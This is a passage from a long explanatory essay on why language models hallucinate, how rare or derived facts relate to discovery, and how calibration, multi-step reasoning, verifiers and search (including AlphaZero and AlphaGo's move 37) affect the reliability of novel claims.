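The results for the two GPT-2 models are more relevant to current chatbots, which mostly share GPT-2's general design. Repeating facts near the end of training made these models' hallucinations worse, and repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and they leave open whether repetition harms the learning of rules such as arithmetic.

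### Errors on papers and medical codes

In tests on real facts, researchers usually can't count how often a fact occurs in the training text, because companies keep that text private. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used a scientific paper's citation count as a substitute in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. Highly cited papers did appear more often in two large open collections of training text.

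Their main measure is the share of all listed names that appear on only one of two lists, the true authors and those the model gave. It therefore counts names the model left out as well as names it made up. The rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and the pattern held for all three models and all eight scientific fields.

The missing mass may not be the main reason for these errors. Kalai and Vempala argued that most references should occur several times in a training text, since even uncited papers appear on their authors' CVs and in several indexes, so they expected made-up references to have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. Zhong and colleagues' multiple-choice test supports this, because it indicated that the models mostly failed to retrieve the authors rather than lacking the information. But multiple choice can make the models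 look more knowledgeable than they are if the wrong options are easy to rule out.

Zhong and colleagues also found that before an open model starts its answer, its activations already encode how prevalent a paper is. This makes it more plausible that a probe trained on settled questions detects familiarity rather than correctness.

Frequency does not always predict errors. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models assign standard codes to medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the hallucination rate was only −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. A condition can be common in hospitals while its code number is rare in public text, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training frequency.

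### Rare in the text, new to people

A fact is rare if it appears only a few times in a particular training text, and it is new to a specified group of people if they don't already know it. The table shows how rarity and human novelty can differ.

| Claim | In the training text | Among people | Could someone derive it from other text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure person's birthday | Once or never | Familiar to the family | No |
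| The number of seeds in an uncut melon | Never | New to everyone | No |
| The product of two eight-digit numbers | Never | New to everyone, very probably | Yes |
| At least 67.2% of the relevant zeta zeros lie on the line (before August 2026) | Never | New to everyone | Yes |

Neither a fact's rarity nor its novelty to people determines whether a model can do better than guess. A model can only guess at a birthday missing from its training data, even if a whole family celebrates it every year. The same is true of the number of seeds in the melon, which would be new to everyone. The zeta bound is just as new to people, but it follows from published mathematics, so a model may be able to work it out.

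Rarity also depends on how developers prepare the training text. They usually remove duplicates, so a fact that fifty websites copied from one press release may appear there only once, as a singleton, even though just as many people know it.

Unpublished arbitrary facts, such as the number of seeds in a particular melon, are both rare and new. The model can only guess the number, and so can everyone else until someone cuts the melon open. If the model guesses evenly among the numbers from 200 to 600, one guess in 401 will be correct, and a detector that flags every guess will wrongly flag that new truth. This false alarm does very little harm, because accepting the guesses would let in 400 wrong numbers for each right one. Flagging a correct theorem does far more harm, since the model may have had good grounds for it.

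### Why the proofs leave out derived claims

The bound doesn't apply to systematic subjects, such as comparing numbers. Suppose a model's training text consists of 10,000 true inequalities between random eight-digit numbers. Almost every inequality occurs only once, so the singleton rate is nearly 100%. If the bound applied, almost everything a calibrated model wrote would be false. But a model that has learned to compare numbers can write new inequalities indefinitely without a mistake.

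Two of the assumptions fail here. False inequalities don't outnumber true ones, because any two different numbers give one of each. And once the model has learned the rule, the inequalities missing from the text are no longer equally likely to be true. A calibrated model still has to give nearly all its probability to new statements, but those statements can be true.

Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts for this reason. They end by asking how making up a book title differs from writing 17 < 124,398, if nobody has written either before. One answer is that a book title is real only if someone has given it to a book, while the inequality is true even if nobody has written it.

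Like the inequality, a hard theorem follows from things already in the text, but a model may need a lot of work to derive it. Until it does, the model may do little better than guess whether the theorem is true, even though the theorem is not an arbitrary fact.

### Singletons and the room for discovery

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) calculated how much discovery the 2024 assumptions allow. They define discovery as generating a true statement that isn't in the training text. If false statements outnumber true ones a million to one and nothing distinguishes them, a model would, on average, put only about a millionth of its probability on missing truths. The assumptions therefore rule out discovery from the start, so the bound can't be evidence that models are unable to make discoveries.

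Their revised theory divides the missing statements into the same mass of arbitrary statements as before and a small frontier of plausible conjectures, each with a probability between α and β of being true, given the training text. On the frontier, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, that ratio ranges from one discovery per nine hallucinations to one discovery per hallucination.

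The singleton rate then limits discoveries as well as errors. For a well-calibrated model and a large training text, the expected share of outputs that are discoveries is between α(1 − ρ)*S* and β*S*. Here ρ is the share that arbitrary statements get of the total probability the model gives to missing statements. With a singleton rate of 20%, the same α and β, and ρ at 0.75, between 0.5% and 10% of outputs would be discoveries. Removing singletons from the training text would lower both limits.

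Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models from two open families on datasets with different singleton rates. The tasks included proposing chemical formulas for materials with given properties and proposing changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries, and the diversity of the training data did not explain the effect. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Repeating facts to reduce hallucination, as Miao and Kearns did, might therefore reduce discovery too.

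The theory fits conjectures better than theorems. If the training text already settles a claim, the theory treats that claim as obvious and groups it with the observed facts. But a theorem can follow from published work and still take experts decades to prove.

The experiments also measured whether a result was new to the model, rather than new to people. An output counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an entry in a test set of results from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Other researchers already had those results, and a correct formula that nobody had reported would have counted as a failure.

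## Claims a model works out rather than recalls

A retrieved claim is one that a model recalls from its training text, and a derived claim is one that it works out from other things it has learned or been given. A model that says Vannevar Bush was born in Middlesex County may have read that, or it may have worked it out after reading that he was born in Everett, Massachusetts, and that Everett is in Middlesex County. Readers often can't tell which happened from the answer alone, as with the Erdős problems whose solutions Aletheia may have recalled or worked out.

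A model's confidence in a claim it recalls is justified if the text was reliable and the model stored it correctly. The model can also be justifiably confident in a claim it works out, even if nobody has written it down, as long as the premises are true and the steps are sound. It could reach such a claim by combining published facts that nobody had combined, learning a pattern that people had missed, or reasoning through many steps.

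### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986, Don Swanson proposed, without any new data, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for this kind of search, he started with papers on Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells less able to change shape. He then looked at papers that covered those properties but didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, and learned that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link between fish oil and Raynaud's, the tendency of platelets to clump together.

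Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help these patients, but no citations or other bibliographic clues linked the two groups. Swanson called unpublished conclusions that follow from published premises "undiscovered public knowledge".

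The link is new relative to what has been published. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, accept that it may have occurred to someone who never published it, and that there is no way to find out.

Two years after the proposal, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a clinical trial, which Swanson cited as support in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the double-blind trial randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. The benefit was limited. PeaceHealth's patient page, *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)*, reports that fish oil reduced the severity of spasms in 5 of 11 people. It helped those with the primary disease but not those whose symptoms came from another condition.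 The page puts fish oil in its middle category, for evidence that is contradictory, insufficient or preliminary.

Joining the two literatures therefore justified a trial, but not much confidence that fish oil works. Swanson and Smalheiser aimed only to point out links worth investigating. If a model gives 90% to each of two independent premises, it should give 81% to both being true. The conclusion about Bush's birthplace follows from its premises alone, so its probability is at least 81%. For fish oil to work, the change in the blood must also be large enough to matter, and no other effect of the oil can cancel it. If there is a 50% chance that both of these conditions hold, the probability that fish oil works is only about 40%.

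An indirect link can also conflict with direct evidence. In another of Swanson and Smalheiser's examples, clinical studies suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect link suggested that it might worsen patients' thinking.

There are also many links to choose from. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the things related to Raynaud's by how many relationships they share with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the discovery with the help of word statistics from MEDLINE, a database of published medical articles, but they already knew the answer. Anyone who generates claims by joining facts this way should give each claim a low probability until there is further evidence for it.

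### Chess concepts that people didn't have

Swanson's premises were all in print, but a model can also learn from data that people have never fully studied or that it generates itself. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it had not been trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people lack.

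AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search, which plays out possible continuations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and found candidate concepts in three steps.

1. Select positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The versions differed in strength by 75 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, so these positions tend to involve things that the program learned late.
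2. Take the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose, along with several worse lines that it considered.
3. Find a vector **v**, with most of its entries zero, such that **v** · **z** is higher along the chosen line than along the worse ones, where **z** is the network's activations at a given point. For a concept that a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these vectors fit only one position or describe something people already understand, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another player could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

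The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from *k* directions from one set or the other. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

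The test measures novelty relative to a sample of human games. A grandmaster may understand an idea without having had the chance to play it, and a pattern missing from human games could be a harmless quirk of AlphaZero's play. The researchers therefore then showed the concepts to people.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

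| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmasters described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

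Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.32 if each concept is treated as one observation, so the result is less certain than it looks. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because they had learned to look for strange moves, and call the study a proof of concept.

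"Solved" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero learned from the results of games, which don't depend on what people have written about the position. The first stage of a language model's training has no such test, since it rewards predicting what people wrote. Later training on problems with checkable answers is closer to AlphaZero's situation.

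Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. This fits the idea that strong play relies on concepts people don't have, though it may only mean that human concepts are harder to detect in the deeper layers.

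### Joining facts without writing them down

A language model has read far more papers than Swanson had, but evidence from small models suggests that it mostly doesn't connect facts from separate papers unless it writes out the steps. Suppose a model learns from one training document that Anna is married to Ben, and from another that Ben was born in Oslo. If it can say where Anna's husband was born without first writing "Ben", researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning.

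*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this with made-up facts that models learned through further training. The models failed completely to combine two facts from separate documents, but Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success when both facts were in the same document or the same prompt. The paper suggests that models combine facts more easily if people have already put them together, but Swanson's facts were valuable because nobody had put them together before.

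A model can fail this way even when it has the knowledge it needs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies of models' internal activations, which found that a model often retrieves the linking item (Ben, in this example) correctly but doesn't use it in its later layers.

Larger models and more training may help, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch by asking for a birth year that could be found only through an intermediate person. Most models did little better than guessing. The largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, showed some ability, but most of it disappeared when there were 500 tokens of background text. The best models of 2026 are probably much larger, so these results may understate what they can do.

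If a detector prompts a model for a one-word answer to "Does fish oil help Raynaud's disease?", a model that has learned both premises may give much the same probabilities as one that has learned neither. The model can combine the premises more easily once it has written them down in the same text. A low confidence score taken before any reasoning is therefore weak evidence against a claim that the model would have to derive.

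### Errors over a chain of steps

Written reasoning lets a model combine many facts, but each step adds a chance of error. If each step is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps that are each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
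|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For a twenty-step chain to be fully correct 95% of the time, each step must be right about 99.74% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all twenty steps depend on one reading of the question, they may all be right or all wrong together, in which case 98% of chains are fully correct. If no chain contains more than one error, 20 × 2% = 40% of chains contain an error and 60% are fully correct. These are the two extremes, so with 98% accuracy per step, the share of fully correct chains must lie between 60% and 98%. The final answer can also be right when a step is wrong, because the step may not matter or a second error may cancel the first. This helps less with a proof, because one faulty step can leave the theorem unproved even if it is true.

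Token probability is a poor guide to the reliability of a chain of reasoning. After a model has written twenty steps ending in "so the total is 59", it usually gives the token "59" in its final answer a probability near 1. That probability mainly reflects how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. To find out how often its reasoning leads to 59, someone has to sample the whole chain repeatedly.

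### Why a base model can be calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the complete answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. For example, when that answer's share is 70%, it should be right on 70% of those questions.

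Nothing in a base model's training explicitly asks for this, since the training only adjusts the probabilities of tokens. The researchers' explanation is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% on its most common answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64 and rescale so that the total is 1, which moves 70% to 60%. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, would fall from

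−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673,

leaving aside the part that depends only on wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

A model writes one token at a time, however, so it has to start making the adjustment at the first token. To do so, it needs to estimate how often it would give each answer. This estimate doesn't have to identify the right answer. For "What is the capital of France?", a model can predict before it writes anything that nearly all its answers will mean Paris. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they can easily predict their own distribution of answers from the question alone. The researchers have only partial proofs for this part of the argument.

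They tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of quiz questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got many more questions wrong.

Calibration of this kind does not guarantee calibration on new claims. It is an average over a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on the whole set but overconfident on a small part of it, such as the questions nobody had answered. The theory also assumes that the answers in the test resemble those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about popular misconceptions, where much of the text is wrong. For the same reason, it gives no reason to expect calibration on a discovery that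 contradicts the literature.

### What reasoning and reinforcement learning change

A model usually can't predict its answer to a hard mathematics problem before working through it, so the theory no longer predicts calibration. In the experiments, base models that reasoned in writing were badly underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, although it made up well below 100% of the samples.

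A detector that flags every answer with less than 80% agreement could raise false alarms on correct claims that a model has derived. If 67% of the model's twenty-step chains reach the right answer and the rest go wrong in different places, the right answer will nearly always be the most common one. Accuracy is then close to 100%, but measured confidence is only 67%, so the detector would flag these answers.

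Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, tends to make the model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and earns one point for a right answer. If it chooses each answer at those rates, its expected score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always chooses the first, its expected score is 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model toward giving the first answer every time. Its confidence, measured by how often it gives that answer, then rises to 100%, although the answer still has only a 60% chance of being right.

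Models further trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. When they also reasoned in writing, they were underconfident on school-level problems but overconfident on a harder set drawn mostly from competition mathematics. If the same pattern holds for research problems, agreement among samples will overstate how reliable the models' claims about them are.

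Nakkiran and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "systematically" breaks calibration, but their closest comparison covers only one family of models. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and that second version after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the responses that raters preferred. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. This method learns from preferences without a full reinforcement-learning loop, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

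The evidence on written reasoning is better. The researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone, using five sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model and three styles of response. Where the add-on could predict this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

### Longer reasoning and reported confidence

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. They propose that the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis, and that each later token makes the text more consistent with it. The model would then report higher confidence whether or not the hypothesis was right.

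In one paper, Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. It then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. With no reasoning, it was right 46% of the time and its average confidence was about 95%. With the longest reasoning, it was right 74% of the time and its confidence was about 98%. The model was overconfident under all four instructions, but least so when it reasoned longest. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 percentage points with no reasoning to about 25 with the longest, which goes against the paper's title.

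Accuracy dipped once, from 73% with brief reasoning to 65% with a structured solution, but the study is too small to make much of that. Only 42% of the responses, including those from a larger model, contained a usable answer and confidence rating, and a model may be more likely to leave out the rating when it is unsure. The paper's main measure is also faulty. It gives a calibration error of 0.015 for the longest reasoning, but this error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.245.

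The study is weak evidence in either direction, but it illustrates that reported confidence can change little while accuracy changes a lot. Someone who saw only the ratings of 95% and 98% could not have told that the number of wrong answers had halved.

### Samples that share a mistake

Repeating a chain of reasoning helps when its errors are random, but not when every sample contains the same mistake, as with the miscopied product. A gap in what the model has learned can also cause the same mistake in every sample. Suppose someone asks a model how many days there were from 1 February to 1 April 1900, and the model has learned only that years divisible by 4 are leap years. It will count 29 days for February and 31 for March, and ten samples will agree on 60. The right answer is 59, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

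The samples can differ in wording and even method but still agree on 60. One chain may count month by month while another subtracts day numbers, but both get the length of February from the same weights. Ten samples from one model are therefore not independent evidence. Hiremath and Hiremath note that their proposed rule for stopping a model before it becomes overconfident would fail here, because it estimates accuracy from agreement among samples.

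Shared mistakes also limit how much larger samples can improve accuracy. Suppose a model has a shared mistake on 5% of questions, while on the rest its chains are right 67% of the time and their wrong answers vary. With enough samples, the most common answer will be right on nearly all of the 95% and wrong on all of the 5%, so going from 50 samples to 5,000 would hardly change accuracy. The questions with shared mistakes would also have the highest agreement, so a detector that used agreement to measure confidence would rank those wrong answers above most of the right ones.

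### Checking each step

Asking a model for its overall confidence in a twenty-step chain of reasoning produces one number for all the steps. If 67% of its chains are correct and it can't identify which ones, it can stay calibrated by answering 67% every time, but those answers won't distinguish correct chains from incorrect ones.

Checking each step uses more information than checking only the final answer, because a checker can compare a single step with a rule, a source or a fresh calculation. "1900 is divisible by 4, so February had 29 days" is easy to test against a calendar, while "the answer is 60" is harder to check on its own. The model can also redo a step that fails. If a checker catches nine of every ten wrong steps and the model repairs all of those, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all twenty steps are right rises from 67% to 96%. The same model,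 checking without a calendar, may approve the leap-year mistake as readily as it made it, so the gain depends on the checker having different sources of error from the model, as Lean does in mathematics.

A checker that makes mistakes can also reject correct derivations, and the risk grows with the number of steps. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, and a filter discards any derivation with a flagged step. A correct twenty-step derivation then has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing, so the filter discards 64% of them. To keep that figure below 5%, the checker would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 390 correct steps.

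## Answers found by search that the model itself thought unlikely

A checker that catches bad steps makes a single derivation more reliable. One that can judge finished answers also makes a model useful even if nearly all its answers are wrong, because someone can generate thousands of answers and keep those that pass. The model may have given a tiny probability to an answer that passes. The best-known example comes from the board game Go.

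### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the grid than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), says in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake.

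Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five months earlier. The version that played Lee used a similar approach, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It had three main parts:

- The **policy network** gives each legal move a probability. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong human player did next. In test positions, its top choice was the human's move 57% of the time.
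- The **value network** estimates who will win from a position. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from games that the program played against itself, each labelled with the winner.
- The **tree search** plays out possible continuations, using both networks.

The search runs many simulations from the current position. At each turn of a simulation, it selects the move with the highest value of

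*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that included this move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of simulations that have included it, *N* is the number that have passed through the position, and *c* is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated, the program combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game, in which a faster, cruder policy plays both sides to the end. It then updates *Q* for every move on the path. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that was selected in the most simulations.

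The formula lets a good move overcome a low *P*, but only after enough simulations. Suppose, with made-up settings, that *c* is 5, untried moves start with a *Q* of 0, and a familiar move with a *P* of 0.5 and a *Q* of 0.1 has received all the simulations so far. A move with a *P* of 1% gets its first simulation after about 70 others, while a move with a *P* of 1 in 10,000 gets its first after about 50,000. If the rare move then leads to positions with a *Q* of 0.3, the search keeps returning to it until it overtakes the familiar one.

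Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value (*Q*) to make up for its low prior probability (*P*). Bailey credits the high *Q* to the value network, which had learned from self-play, because the quick games used a policy trained on human moves. Bailey also found nothing in the 2016 paper that guarantees the search tries every legal move, so AlphaGo might have missed this one.

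### What "one in ten thousand" measured

The most often quoted figure about move 37 comes from a post Google published at the end of the match, which said that, based on the company's data, the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui giving the same figure for the chance of "a player selecting that move", which he attributes to AlphaGo's calculations. The figure probably came from the policy network, because that was the part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves.

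So the figure is an estimate of how unfamiliar the move was to people, not of how likely it was to be good or how confident AlphaGo was in it after searching. With 250 legal moves, the average probability is 1 in 250, and most moves far below that are bad. The policy network's 57% success rate doesn't show that its estimates are accurate for moves this rare.

A person can find such moves too. Google gives the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for the program's move and for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he went on to win.

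AlphaGo used search to evaluate move 37, but the search relied on estimates, so it did not prove that the move was good. Hassabis calls the move decisive. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* disagrees, citing expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, although AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo. Later analysis supports the choice of move. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the newer program KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. But KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so it may share some of AlphaGo's errors.

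People's surprise was also a poor guide to a move's quality during the match. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, but Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that it might have been a creative and effective new move.

### Many samples and a verifier

The simplest way to search with a language model is to ask it the same question many times and run a verifier on every answer. If each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right is

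1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For an answer as unlikely as move 37, with *p* = 1/10,000, the formula gives these figures:

| Samples | Chance of at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

On average, 10,000 samples contain one right answer, but 37% of such batches contain none.

A detector based on agreement would throw these answers away, and so would taking the most common answer, however many samples there are.

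The formula applies to the success rate on a single question, not to an average over many. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per sample of solving one of 100 open problems and no chance of solving the other 99. Its average success rate is 1 in 10,000. Applying the formula to that average would suggest that 10,000 samples per problem would solve about 63 of the problems, but they would solve only one.

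The result then depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. The next table assumes that it accepts every right answer and *p* is still 1/10,000.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Wrong answers accepted per 10,000 samples | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 99% |

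The verifier in the first row passes about 100 wrong answers for each right one because the base rate is so low. If a model is right 60% of the time, more than 99% of the answers that pass the same verifier will be right. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the numbers of right and wrong answers that pass grow at the same rate. The verifier's error rate has to be well below *p*.

The table also treats the verifier's errors as random, which is optimistic. If a verifier has a weakness, such as accepting any proof that cites a certain false lemma, 10,000 varied attempts are likely to include one that exploits it, and that wrong answer will pass every time. An error rate measured on a few hundred ordinary wrong answers can easily miss such a weakness. Formal proof checkers come closest to the last row of the table.

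### Search that builds on partial progress

Repeated sampling starts from scratch each time. A search needs far fewer attempts if it can detect a partial success and build on it.

Evolutionary program search can find a program that a language model would have been very unlikely to write in one attempt. The software keeps a pool of programs, each with a score such as its running time. It shows some of the better ones to the model, asks for an improved version, runs the result, and adds it to the pool if it scores well. Suppose the best program requires four improvements to the first one, and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of finding each. The chance of finding all four in a single attempt is 1 in 10,000, so the model would need 10,000 attempts on average. If the software keeps each improvement as the model finds it, the model needs an average of ten attempts per improvement, or 40 in all.

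The reduction in attempts depends on the score. If the first three changes don't raise the score until the fourth is made, the software will discard them and the search will again need 10,000 attempts. *Q* in AlphaGo's formula plays the same role as the score by letting the search abandon a bad line without playing every game to the end.

Hassabis presents two of DeepMind's later systems as successors to AlphaGo. AlphaEvolve explores computer code to find more efficient algorithms, and it found a new way to multiply matrices. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's search and training methods to prove formal mathematical statements. In such a proof search, a model proposes the next step and a proof checker rejects any step that breaks the rules. Valid steps may still lead nowhere, so the search also needs to estimate which partial proofs are promising. A bad estimate can make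 the search waste time or miss a proof, but it can't make the checker accept a false one. AutoDiscovery's tree search lacked this protection because it rewarded changes in the model's own answers.

### Training makes the found answers probable

Developers can train a model on what its search found. The network in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. In each position, the network guided a search of 1,600 simulations. Training then moved the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices, and its estimate of who would win toward the result of the game. For example, if 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations began with one move, the training target for that move could be 75%, even if the network had given the move only 2% before the search. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

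After three days of training by self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

In the original AlphaGo, the policy network's probability for a move was both the program's first estimate of whether to search it and a forecast of how likely people were to play it. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, so a low probability from its network was not evidence that people would find a move unfamiliar. Language models start out like the original AlphaGo, with a base policy that forecasts human text, but they move away from forecasting as developers train them on rewarded answers.

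A statement such as "the model thought this unlikely" therefore needs a stage attached.

| Stage | In AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before search | The policy's probability for a move | The base policy's probability for an answer |
| During search | The average result of simulations through the move | The scores of partial answers |
| After search | The share of simulations that chose the move | The verifier's decision |
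| After training on the results | The new policy's probability for the move | The trained model's probability for the answer |

Even after long training, a network can be much stronger with search than without it. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. That is a gap of 2,130 points, and a gap of 200 means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

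Training can make errors probable in the same way. In the first row of the verifier table, 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. If a developer trains a model on those answers, any wrong answer that the verifier accepts repeatedly will become more probable with each round of training, until the model gives it consistently. An agreement-based detector would then pass an error that it would have flagged before training.

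### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base policy?

AlphaGo Zero's result suggests that training can take a policy very far from where it started, but whether that holds for language models is disputed. Some argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do if sampled enough times, while others argue that it can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

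The dispute is about degree. A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so no finite answer is strictly impossible under the base policy. "Beyond the base policy" therefore has to mean too rare to turn up in a stated number of samples.

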